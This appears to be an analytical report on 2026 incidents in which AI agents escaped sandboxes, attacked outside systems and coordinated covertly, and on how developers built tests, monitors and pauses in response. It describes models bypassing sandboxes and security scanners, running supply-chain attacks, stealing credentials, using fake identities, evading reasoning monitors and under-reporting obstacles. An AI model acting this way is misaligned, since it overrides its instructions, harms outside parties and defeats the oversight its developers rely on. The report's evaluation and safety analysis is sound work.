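The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built such a test in 2026 from recent cases of models carrying out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others install. Those cases presumably included AISI's own incident that July, when an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project.

The builder first reconstructs the setting, including any obstacle the agent met. AISI's agents faced difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), other language models simulated the result of every command, so the agents could not reach a real network. A fake setting must also be convincing, which is difficult. In an experiment AISI published in April, an agent in a sandbox worked out the institute's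 name despite countermeasures.

The builder then defines the unwanted act precisely, before anyone runs the test. "Attacking outsiders" is too vague, because one scorer might count a scan of somebody's server and another might count only a break-in. The builder also has to decide what a well-behaved model would do instead. In OpenAI's tests of office work, for example, every task can be finished safely, so an impossible task can't explain a failure.

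Next, the builder varies the details, such as the names, the files and the wording of the instructions. This makes it harder for a model to pass by recognising one story, and can reveal which details affect its behaviour. According to its system card, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when AISI's instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs.

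The test has to run many times because a model's output is partly random. People can't read hundreds of long transcripts, so another model usually has to score them, and somebody should compare a sample of its scores with human judgements. METR's investigators had good reason to worry about this when GPT-5.6 Sol summarised an attack without making clear that it was deceptive.

Finally, the developer sets some variants aside and never uses them to train the model or adjust its safeguards. If a repaired model passes the variants it trained on but fails the ones set aside, it has not learned to apply the rule beyond its training examples.

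### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI has described one case from the first failures to the model's return to use. In May 2026, it announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and was letting staff use it on a limited scale, under monitoring. Staff soon saw behaviour that pre-deployment tests had missed.

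In one case, a model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. It had been told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. Under the contest's rules, entrants submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those rules instead. A sandbox blocked it from posting there, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and posted the result publicly.

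OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

Earlier models had stopped trying when they met the same barrier. A test that ended after half an hour would probably have passed this model too, because it had not yet found the weakness. A test also needs to define the unwanted act carefully. Posting in public could have been a mistake about which instruction took priority, but getting past the sandbox was a separate and more serious act. A test that scored only the public post would not distinguish between them.

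In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to its problem, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation server. When a security scanner blocked a credential, the model disguised it and continued, telling the user what it was doing. OpenAI uses this case to explain why it stopped relying on checks of single actions.

OpenAI paused access and built tests from the failures it had seen, aiming to match the variety and length of real work. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs and made the model's work easier for users to inspect. Finally, it built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session.

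To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It didn't say how many replays it ran or what share of misaligned actions the safeguards caught. Its description would fit catching 8 of 10 misaligned actions or 80 of 100. In the first case, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. In the second, the range would be 71% to 87%.

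Another weakness of replays, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that the model does not always repeat the misaligned action, partly because of randomness and partly because the rebuilt environment is imperfect. A replay without a misaligned action is therefore no evidence that the safeguard works. The useful figure is the share of the model's misaligned actions during replays that the safeguard catches.

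The severity judgements also deserve some caution. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to kill every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The event was trivial in terms of harm, but a reviewer who counted warning signs might have rated it higher.

OpenAI's most valuable claim in this account is that improving the model on the incident-derived tests made it behave more safely in later use. If so, the tests measure something that matters outside the test. But OpenAI published no figures for this either, and it made several other changes at about the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much the tests contributed.

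OpenAI then restored limited access. It published its account several weeks later, on 20 July, and had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in that time. The same day, its responders linked other OpenAI agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Testing for attacks outside the task

After the intrusion, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its assigned target while attempting ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the harness and system prompt of an OpenAI product could cut this rate by more than 99% compared with the short, generic prompts the company uses for research models.

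OpenAI measured this itself and published neither the starting rate nor the number of runs. Its technical report calls the product ChatGPT in one place and Codex, the company's coding agent, in another. The word "could" leaves open that the 100-fold fall was the best of several results. Because the harness and the prompt changed together, the result does not show which of them caused the fall.

The September system card seems to describe the same test or one derived from it. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and, as a honeypot, planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby service that the agent was not supposed to attack. Reaching that copy takes about as much effort as solving one of the easier problems. With its reasoning budget at the maximum and no production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and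 it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

If 55.4% was also the starting rate in the earlier experiments, a 100-fold fall would bring it to about 0.6%. A developer would need around 500 runs without an attack to be reasonably confident that the rate was no higher than that.

Tests without safeguards may well greatly exaggerate the danger this behaviour poses to customers of OpenAI's own products. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were research models in a test, so they did not have the production prompt or harness. The rate without safeguards is the relevant one for a developer's own staff and for anyone those models might reach. The protection may also weaken on long tasks if it depends on the model remembering its system prompt, which OpenAI's long-running model had trouble doing.

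The effect of instructions also varies greatly from one test to another:

| Change in instructions | Model | Rate before | Rate after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production harness and prompt, hacking test | Not named | Not given | Not given | Up to 100-fold or more |
| Internet explicitly out of scope, AISI's simulation | Astra | 12.0% | 0.4% | 30-fold |
| Rules on when to ask the user first, office tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 2.4-fold |
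| The same rules, office tasks | Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 1.1-fold |

The office tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions. A failure could be an unauthorised purchase or a data leak. Adding the rules helped Sol considerably but made little difference to Astra, which had fewer failures to begin with. A developer therefore has to test a model both with and without safeguards, because it can't work out the customer's risk by dividing the failure rate without safeguards by 100.

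OpenAI also ran auto-review, a second model that checks an agent's riskier commands, on recordings from the intrusion. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording tested. This kind of replay measures only the reviewer, because a recorded agent can't react to a refusal by looking for another way, as a live one might.

OpenAI tested that possibility separately, starting each run just after auto-review had refused a request. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, and exploited gaps in the reviewer's set-up in 0.3%. Astra made no such attempts.

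### AISI's live runs and its simulation

AISI's July incident unintentionally provided a measure of how often agents took unsanctioned actions. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 such actions across 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. The affected runs were therefore 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of the 35 Sol runs (3%). None of the other 44 runs, which were spread across five other models, was affected.

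Besides the open internet access and the missing safeguards, the instructions may have contributed. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that agents were allowed to attack and some they were not, but did not specify how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules. This mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents broke the rules even with the correct instructions.

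The plausible range for Mythos 5 is wider than the usual statistical formula's range of about 11% to 35%, because the formula assumes that the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent.

AISI's later simulation was a cleaner test of each model. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The models' hacking filters were off again. OpenAI's system card, published 25 days before these results, gives a lower figure for Astra, 12%, perhaps because the mix of scenarios or the definition of an attack differed.

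Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A strict scorer would count the attack that followed as unsanctioned, while a lenient one might blame the reply, since a human colleague given the same answer could reasonably feel authorised to go ahead. Neither interpretation helps the developer much, because automated replies are common where agents work unattended.

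### Why the rates can't be ranked

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in three of these tests, and its rates were very different:

| Test | Unwanted act | Setting | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's July runs | Any unsanctioned action on the live internet | Hacking exercises, some with faulty prompts | 3% | Not tested |
| AISI's simulation | A completed supply-chain attack | Simulated internet | 6.3% | 29.2% |
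| OpenAI's honeypot | A substantial attack on a planted service | The hardest problems, maximum reasoning | 55.4% | 0% |

All three ran without the usual hacking safeguards. Sol's rates differ mainly because the tests counted different acts on tasks of different difficulty. OpenAI deliberately chose the hardest problems for the honeypot, so the 55.4% rate applies to conditions that a customer will almost never create.

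The order of the models also changes, with Astra looking far better than Sol on OpenAI's test and far worse on AISI's. Ability may explain some of the gap, because AISI counted completed attacks and a weaker model can score well by trying and failing. But Astra also took part in other unsanctioned activities at a higher rate, such as using fake identities to deceive developers. OpenAI's training may also have discouraged the behaviour more in one setting than in the other. OpenAI penalises cheating during training, and stealing a planted answer is more obviously cheating than attacking a software project to get past an obstacle.

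Astra may also have behaved differently because it often suspected that AISI's internet was fake, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded that its target was simulated, we could learn little from the 29.2% about how it would treat real targets. AISI isn't sure whether this was the case, and it notes that in earlier incidents models from other companies acted against real systems after wrongly deciding they were simulated.

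Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a sandbox-escape rate of 1.5%, and Astra has a honeypot score of zero. These figures don't establish which is safer. No agent in AISI's July runs tried to escape its sandbox, because AISI had given the agents the internet access they used. The runs that produced fake identities and malicious code would therefore have scored 0% on a measure of sandbox escapes.

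Comparisons between models are most useful within a single test that gives every model the same tasks, tools, reasoning budget and scorer. Even then, they rank the models only on the behaviour tested, in that setting.

### Before and after a repair

Suppose a developer builds a test from an incident and runs it 200 times. The model misbehaves in 12 runs. The developer repairs the model and runs the test another 200 times, and it misbehaves in 2.

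| | Failures | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 12 of 200 | 6% | 3.5–10.2% |
| After the repair | 2 of 200 | 1% | 0.3–3.6% |

The developer can be fairly confident that the rate on this test fell, even though the intervals overlap very slightly. If the repair had done nothing, a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen only about 1% of the time.

The size of the reduction is much less certain. The observed failure rate is one sixth of what it was, but the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about a quarter to 26-fold. Even if the product were used only in situations like those in the test, 10,000 of them a day would still produce between about 30 and 360 failures.

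The calculation assumes 200 independent runs, but developers often write fewer scenarios and repeat each one. With 20 scenarios run ten times each, the results for each scenario will tend to agree, because some scenarios elicit the behaviour more often than others. If the correlation within a scenario is 0.3, the 200 runs contain about as much information as 54 independent ones. The intervals widen to roughly 2–16% and 0.1–8%, so the improvement could be due to chance. Writing more scenarios would narrow the intervals more than repeating the same 20.

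The way the developer picked the scenarios can also make a repair look more effective than it is. If the developer tried many scenarios once each and kept those in which the model failed, some of the failures will have been due to chance, and the model will fail less often in those scenarios next time even without a repair. The developer can guard against this by rerunning the old model alongside the repaired one.

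It also matters where the last two failures occurred. If 50 of the 200 runs used unseen variants and both failures were among them, the failure rate on those variants would be 4%. That is hardly better than the original 6%, although 50 runs are too few to be sure.

A drop in failures from 12 to 2 does not prove that investigators identified the right cause, because the repair might have made the model more cautious in general. That caution might also make the model refuse legitimate work, so the developer should measure how often it finishes ordinary tasks before and after the repair.

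### Preparing for the last incident

Tests based on past incidents may miss the next failure because it may be different. A model that has stopped attacking planted services on hacking problems can still misbehave in a way nobody has thought of. OpenAI concedes that its honeypot test, which uses only two planted services, is limited evidence about other tasks. AISI calls detecting failures that earlier models never showed an "urgent and open technical question".

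Some evidence suggests that Astra's improvement extends beyond the cases closest to the Hugging Face intrusion, but the improvement is uneven. OpenAI tested how models react when an ordinary work task runs into a warning, such as a message denying access. Sol saw the barrier and looked for a way around it in 64% of runs. Astra did so in 19%, although its rate had fallen to zero on the test built in response to the intrusion. The comparison is rough, because most of the warnings involved low stakes and a reasonable employee might look for a way around some of them.

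A developer can also replay a large amount of ordinary work, which does not require guessing what will go wrong. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex and removed the final turn of each conversation. Two models, Sol and Astra, each generated a new final turn, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor then checked the results for 11 kinds of misaligned behaviour.

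Sol received 73 flags for serious misbehaviour, which OpenAI defines as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. Astra received 34, about 53% fewer, and a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. The replay also showed that Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, which a test derived from an incident might have missed.

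There are two reasons to be cautious about the 53%. Replacing only the last turn could miss behaviour that develops over a long conversation. More importantly, the monitor relied largely on the models' reasoning text, and OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the missing flags may therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor could no longer detect.

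### Leakage into training

A test loses much of its value once the model has learned the answers. This can happen deliberately, if a developer trains on the test cases until the model passes, or by accident, if published descriptions of an incident end up in the training data. The agents in the July attack had read the paper that described their test.

OpenAI says that it did not build honeypot exercises to train Astra for the test. It built the tests on refusals from auto-review and on warnings only after Astra's training was complete. This design is strong because Astra can't have trained on cases that did not yet exist. But it works fully only once, because OpenAI will know Astra's scores when it trains the next model. Even developers who never train on the test itself may keep whichever training changes improve the score. Some variants of the tests therefore need to stay with people who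 don't train the model. AISI or another outside evaluator could hold them and report only the results.

A model can recognise that it is being tested even when the test cases are kept secret. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it could do. Apollo does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical essay on LessWrong, argues that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour could be a warning sign.

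OpenAI checked whether the models recognised its replay of Codex tasks as a test. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the runs, and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI removed every task on which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Test recognition is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, though a model can suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

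### Tests that cause incidents

Rebuilding the conditions of an attack is risky if the agent can reach real targets. Before July 2026, evaluators commonly gave agents internet access and switched off filters to measure the most a model could do. AISI had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had some warning, because on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned actions, it reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

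AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI has since decided that evaluators must justify internet access each time. It is adding monitors that can block an agent during a run, and it now checks more carefully that the intended route to a solution works. This last check addresses a cause that AISI's incident shared with OpenAI's.

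A simulated internet protects outsiders but is less realistic, and the results are harder to interpret if the model treats the setting as possibly fake. For a test built from an attack on real people, the added safety is worth these drawbacks. An evaluator who needs more realism can copy real software into a sealed network instead of connecting the test to the internet.

Disconnecting a test from the internet does not prevent other mistakes. In December, AISI tested Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on its hardest simulated company network, with no internet access. The models succeeded in all 23 runs that were not cut short. But a misconfiguration had given them more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The error made the scores harder to interpret, because the models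 had in effect started inside the network. In July, a comparable error in the prompts had helped push agents towards real people on the open internet.

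## What changes inside the company

Testing a model's behaviour protects people only if someone has to act on the result. AI companies set out many of these duties in safety frameworks, which are published rules on which risks trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. OpenAI's framework starts from a model's capabilities, but the 2026 incidents were about how models behaved, so OpenAI had to write new rules while still dealing with the damage.

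### Duties at a capability threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of capability, High and Critical, in areas such as cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it must also minimise that risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The company is also supposed to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

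A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a high-level goal.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that settled the question. Astra got a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore wrote a new test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two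 previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser. OpenAI assigned Astra the Critical level on 1 September and released it two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI had spent several weeks on the safeguards, delaying parts of Astra's development and release, so two days is less hasty than it looks. The safeguards had to cover two routes to harm. The first is a malicious user. Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's test attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters outside the model have to catch the attempts Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first.

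The second route is the model acting without authorisation, which OpenAI addressed through training and through the monitor that can pause a customer's agent. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these protections may also stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Reaching the Critical level does not prevent a release. By late November, OpenAI had released at least four models at that level. One of them, GPT-6.1 Terra, is a cheap model for high-volume work. OpenAI gives the example of copying details from invoices into accounting software.

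### What the threshold leaves out

The threshold is based on the most a model can do, so two equally capable models are placed at the same level even if one stays within its instructions and the other often doesn't. OpenAI applies the resulting duties to a model's unauthorised actions only after the model's capability has crossed the threshold.

Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical, so neither of the models that broke into Hugging Face had that status. The duties at the High level depend on release, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. In July, the framework's thresholds therefore did not oblige the company to protect outsiders from the prototype while testing it.

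OpenAI's separate framework for its legal duties comes closer. It covers some models that only employees use, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight, but OpenAI says only that the framework applies to internal use "in some cases".

The threshold also doesn't help the person who receives an alert. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, recommends safeguards to OpenAI's leadership, and a board committee oversees the process. This suits a launch decision, which can take weeks. On 27 June, however, on-call staff had to decide whether to stop a hacking test in which agents had begun to use a shared service to reach other systems. They already knew the agents were good at hacking, but they needed a rule about agents that leave their assigned task and a clear statement of who had the authority to stop them.

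Adding behavioural tests is only a partial remedy. Anthropic audited its models' behaviour before release, but admits that these audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it found in its own intrusions. It had never tested them on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the target was real and had no solution within the rules, but it has since added one.

### OpenAI's August pause

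Immediately after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed these workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a further step, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to release.

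The company had two reasons for the pause, the intrusion and the early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. Outsiders cannot tell whether either would have been enough by itself, so the pause is weaker evidence of a new concern with behaviour than it may seem.

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting higher safety and security requirements for the environment. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

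The new monitoring will be a greater burden over time than the pause was. OpenAI now has to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If total computing power stayed the same, about 83% would go to running the models and 17% to monitoring.

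The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030. Sam Altman told the newsletter writer Alex Heath that safety mattered more "than any company's momentum", but that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon. Astra launched 16 days after the pause was announced.

### OpenAI's September pause

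Containment failed again about three weeks after the large training run resumed. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. In one incident from that period, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

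Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environment. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet, and found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown tools, and resumed training on 1 October. It announced this three weeks later, along with a flaw the agents had found in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

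OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that take more effort, and the July agents spent days on one. An estimate of how many weaknesses the search missed would be more useful.

OpenAI could roughly estimate how many weaknesses remain unfound by comparing the results of two teams. Suppose one team finds 10 weaknesses, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, so it probably finds about 40% of all the weaknesses. If its 8 are 40% of the total, the total is about 20. The teams have found 14 different weaknesses between them, which leaves about 6. This assumes that the teams search independently. Two teams made up of copies of the same model would tend to find the same weaknesses and miss the same ones, so the true number left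 would probably be higher.

OpenAI also changed the conditions of training at the restart. Agents had reached the internet in July through the shared package service, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes building "an offline world" instead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that training its most advanced models without live internet access is the responsible approach for now. This concedes more than either pause, since the company gives up something useful for as long as the policy lasts. The policy does not protect people outside the company from a released model, which needs the internet for much of its work.

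### Anthropic's halts and staff moves

After finding its own intrusions, Anthropic paused outside organisations' cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal evaluations. It had relied mainly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Before restarting the internal tests, it built a monitor that blocks attempted escapes before they run, and moved the riskiest tests to stronger sandboxes.

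Outside evaluators could resume once they committed to sealing the environment by default, having the model search for holes in it under close supervision, and confirming that each exercise has a solution. They also have to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If somebody has left the connection open, the instruction still applies, but the description is false and may lead the model to conclude that the real internet is a simulation, as happened in Anthropic's intrusions.

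Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It needed a different version of the monitor there, one that would not give the model an incentive to hide its behaviour.

The company had some experimental evidence that faulty training environments were worth stopping for. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training and several released Claude models misbehaved less. This is close to the controlled comparison that would help explain the Hugging Face intrusion. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but because the model was trained only on hackable environments, it doesn't show how much the few that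 remain in an ordinary training mix contribute.

Some changes that look like responses to the July incidents began earlier. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks. It also began an effort that month in which it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. But Anthropic overlooked evaluations, where the intrusions happened. It was worried about attackers and about agents inside its own systems, while its outside evaluators were running models in systems it did not control.

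By December, most of the work that the two companies had stopped was running again.

| What stopped in 2026 | When | What had to change first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, disclosed 18 August | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Resumed |
| OpenAI: largest planned training run | Until 28 August | New requirements for its environment | Resumed |
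| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most advanced models | About 20 September to 1 October | Repairs after agents' escape attempts; no live internet | Resumed |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Better behaviour | GPT-6.2 Astra released instead, 17 November |
| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | After the July discovery | Evaluators' commitment to new practices | Resumed by 31 August |
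| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | New monitor, manual review of some environments | Mostly resumed by 31 August |

Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that it made this decision independently of any safety incidents.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards, according to a New York Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI's own explanation, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), was milder. OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

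After the GPT-4o sycophancy episode, OpenAI had promised that a model's behaviour could block its launch, and in this case it did. Capability is very unlikely to have been the obstacle, because OpenAI had released the previous Astra at the Critical level that same month. The decision left OpenAI without a new version of its best model for nearly two months, while it was raising money and competing closely with Anthropic.

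The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed is much less clear. OpenAI described the problem in general terms, and a description like "not as good as we wanted" doesn't commit it to anything when the next model is ready. OpenAI says the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That sounds like a version of the fault that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have applied the standard more leniently the second time. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests to tell which.

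In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi points to two further results in OpenAI's safety documentation. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at spotting them. This is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it, because a model could get similar scores whether its behaviour had stayed the same or had become worse and better hidden.

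### Who can stop a run

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion ends with a plan for handling the next one. Agents that pass notes to each other didn't fit neatly into either of the company's existing response plans, so OpenAI is adding a protocol for misalignment to the one for safety incidents. It has four parts:

- A list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity. It includes attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting around another organisation's security.
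- A route from the monitor or employee who notices the behaviour to the people who assess it.
- The names of the teams that must take part.
- Decision rights, which settle who may pause a run, isolate systems, notify the people affected and approve a restart.

Under this list, the OpenAI team that saw the notes in May would have had to escalate them because they met the condition about coordination, even though they had done no harm. The right to approve a restart addresses the decision to resume cybersecurity tests on 7 July, two days after responders found that agents had taken over an internal service.

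The most severe alerts now page safety, security and research staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. In June, responders let a test continue because they did not see sufficient reason to stop it. Under the 30-minute rule for pausing experiments, they would now need sufficient reason to let it continue. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

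How much work the rule disrupts depends on how quickly staff can dismiss false alarms. Suppose that 20 severe alerts arrive in a month, one of them is real, and staff can dismiss 15 of the 19 false ones in time. They would pause five runs, four of them needlessly. That may be acceptable, but a team that stops four healthy runs a month will come under pressure from colleagues whose work it interrupts. A duty to end an experiment would protect responders from that pressure better than an "option" to end it. If researchers can appeal to an executive with a launch date to meet, the responders' written authority could have little effect.

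Similar rules now apply during training. OpenAI plans to set thresholds that determine whether it contains a problem at once, corrects it during the run or waits until the next run. OpenAI also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before more employees could use it. This would be the most relevant new check for a model like the July prototype, because it applies even if there is no plan to release the model.

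Board oversight changed less. OpenAI presents the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee of its foundation's board as established bodies that reviewed the repairs. In November it wrote that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. A board committee is most useful when executives have a strong reason to go ahead, as they did earlier in the year, when two employees warned them about weak monitoring and they kept to the release schedule. The committee can correct a decision like that only if such warnings reach it without going through the executives who made the decision.

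### Safety cases before training

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power often require a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer makes a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Ortega proposes a version called a "national security case" for extreme threats from released models.

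On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed applying this approach before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

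In an imaginary case for one run, the main claim could be that agents in the run will not harm anyone outside the company. One supporting claim is that the agents can't reach the internet, based on tests in which teams of agents tried to get out and failed. Another is that monitors would notice an attempt, based on the share of planted attempts they caught. In September, the first supporting claim would have been false, since the agents did get out. OpenAI would have had to repair the environment and repeat the test, or rely more heavily on the monitors and show that they were good enough to support the main claim.

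The main advantage of written claims over a capability threshold is that when an incident occurs, such as agents passing notes through a package service, somebody can look up which claim it contradicts and which runs depend on that claim. The responders on 5 July treated the takeover of the service as a security breach, so they revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. If OpenAI had also had a written claim that separate runs could not communicate, the message board found in June would have contradicted it, and blocking those routes would not have been enough to re-establish the claim.

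OpenAI concedes that full safety cases are an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. An aircraft engineer can test a wing to destruction and expect the next wing to be much the same, but a test result for one version of a model may not hold after another week of training. A model that recognises it is being tested can weaken the evidence further. Another problem is that the developer both writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced, along with a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

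### Checks from outside

Outside reviewers have already found problems that OpenAI's own staff had missed. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training. A stricter arrangement would require the reviewers to confirm the repairs before training restarted.

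Anthropic has given METR better terms for investigating its four intrusions than OpenAI gave investigators for the Hugging Face incident. The investigation runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both agree. METR can read transcripts from outside the incident dates, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. OpenAI had limited the investigators to one week of July and excluded questions about training.

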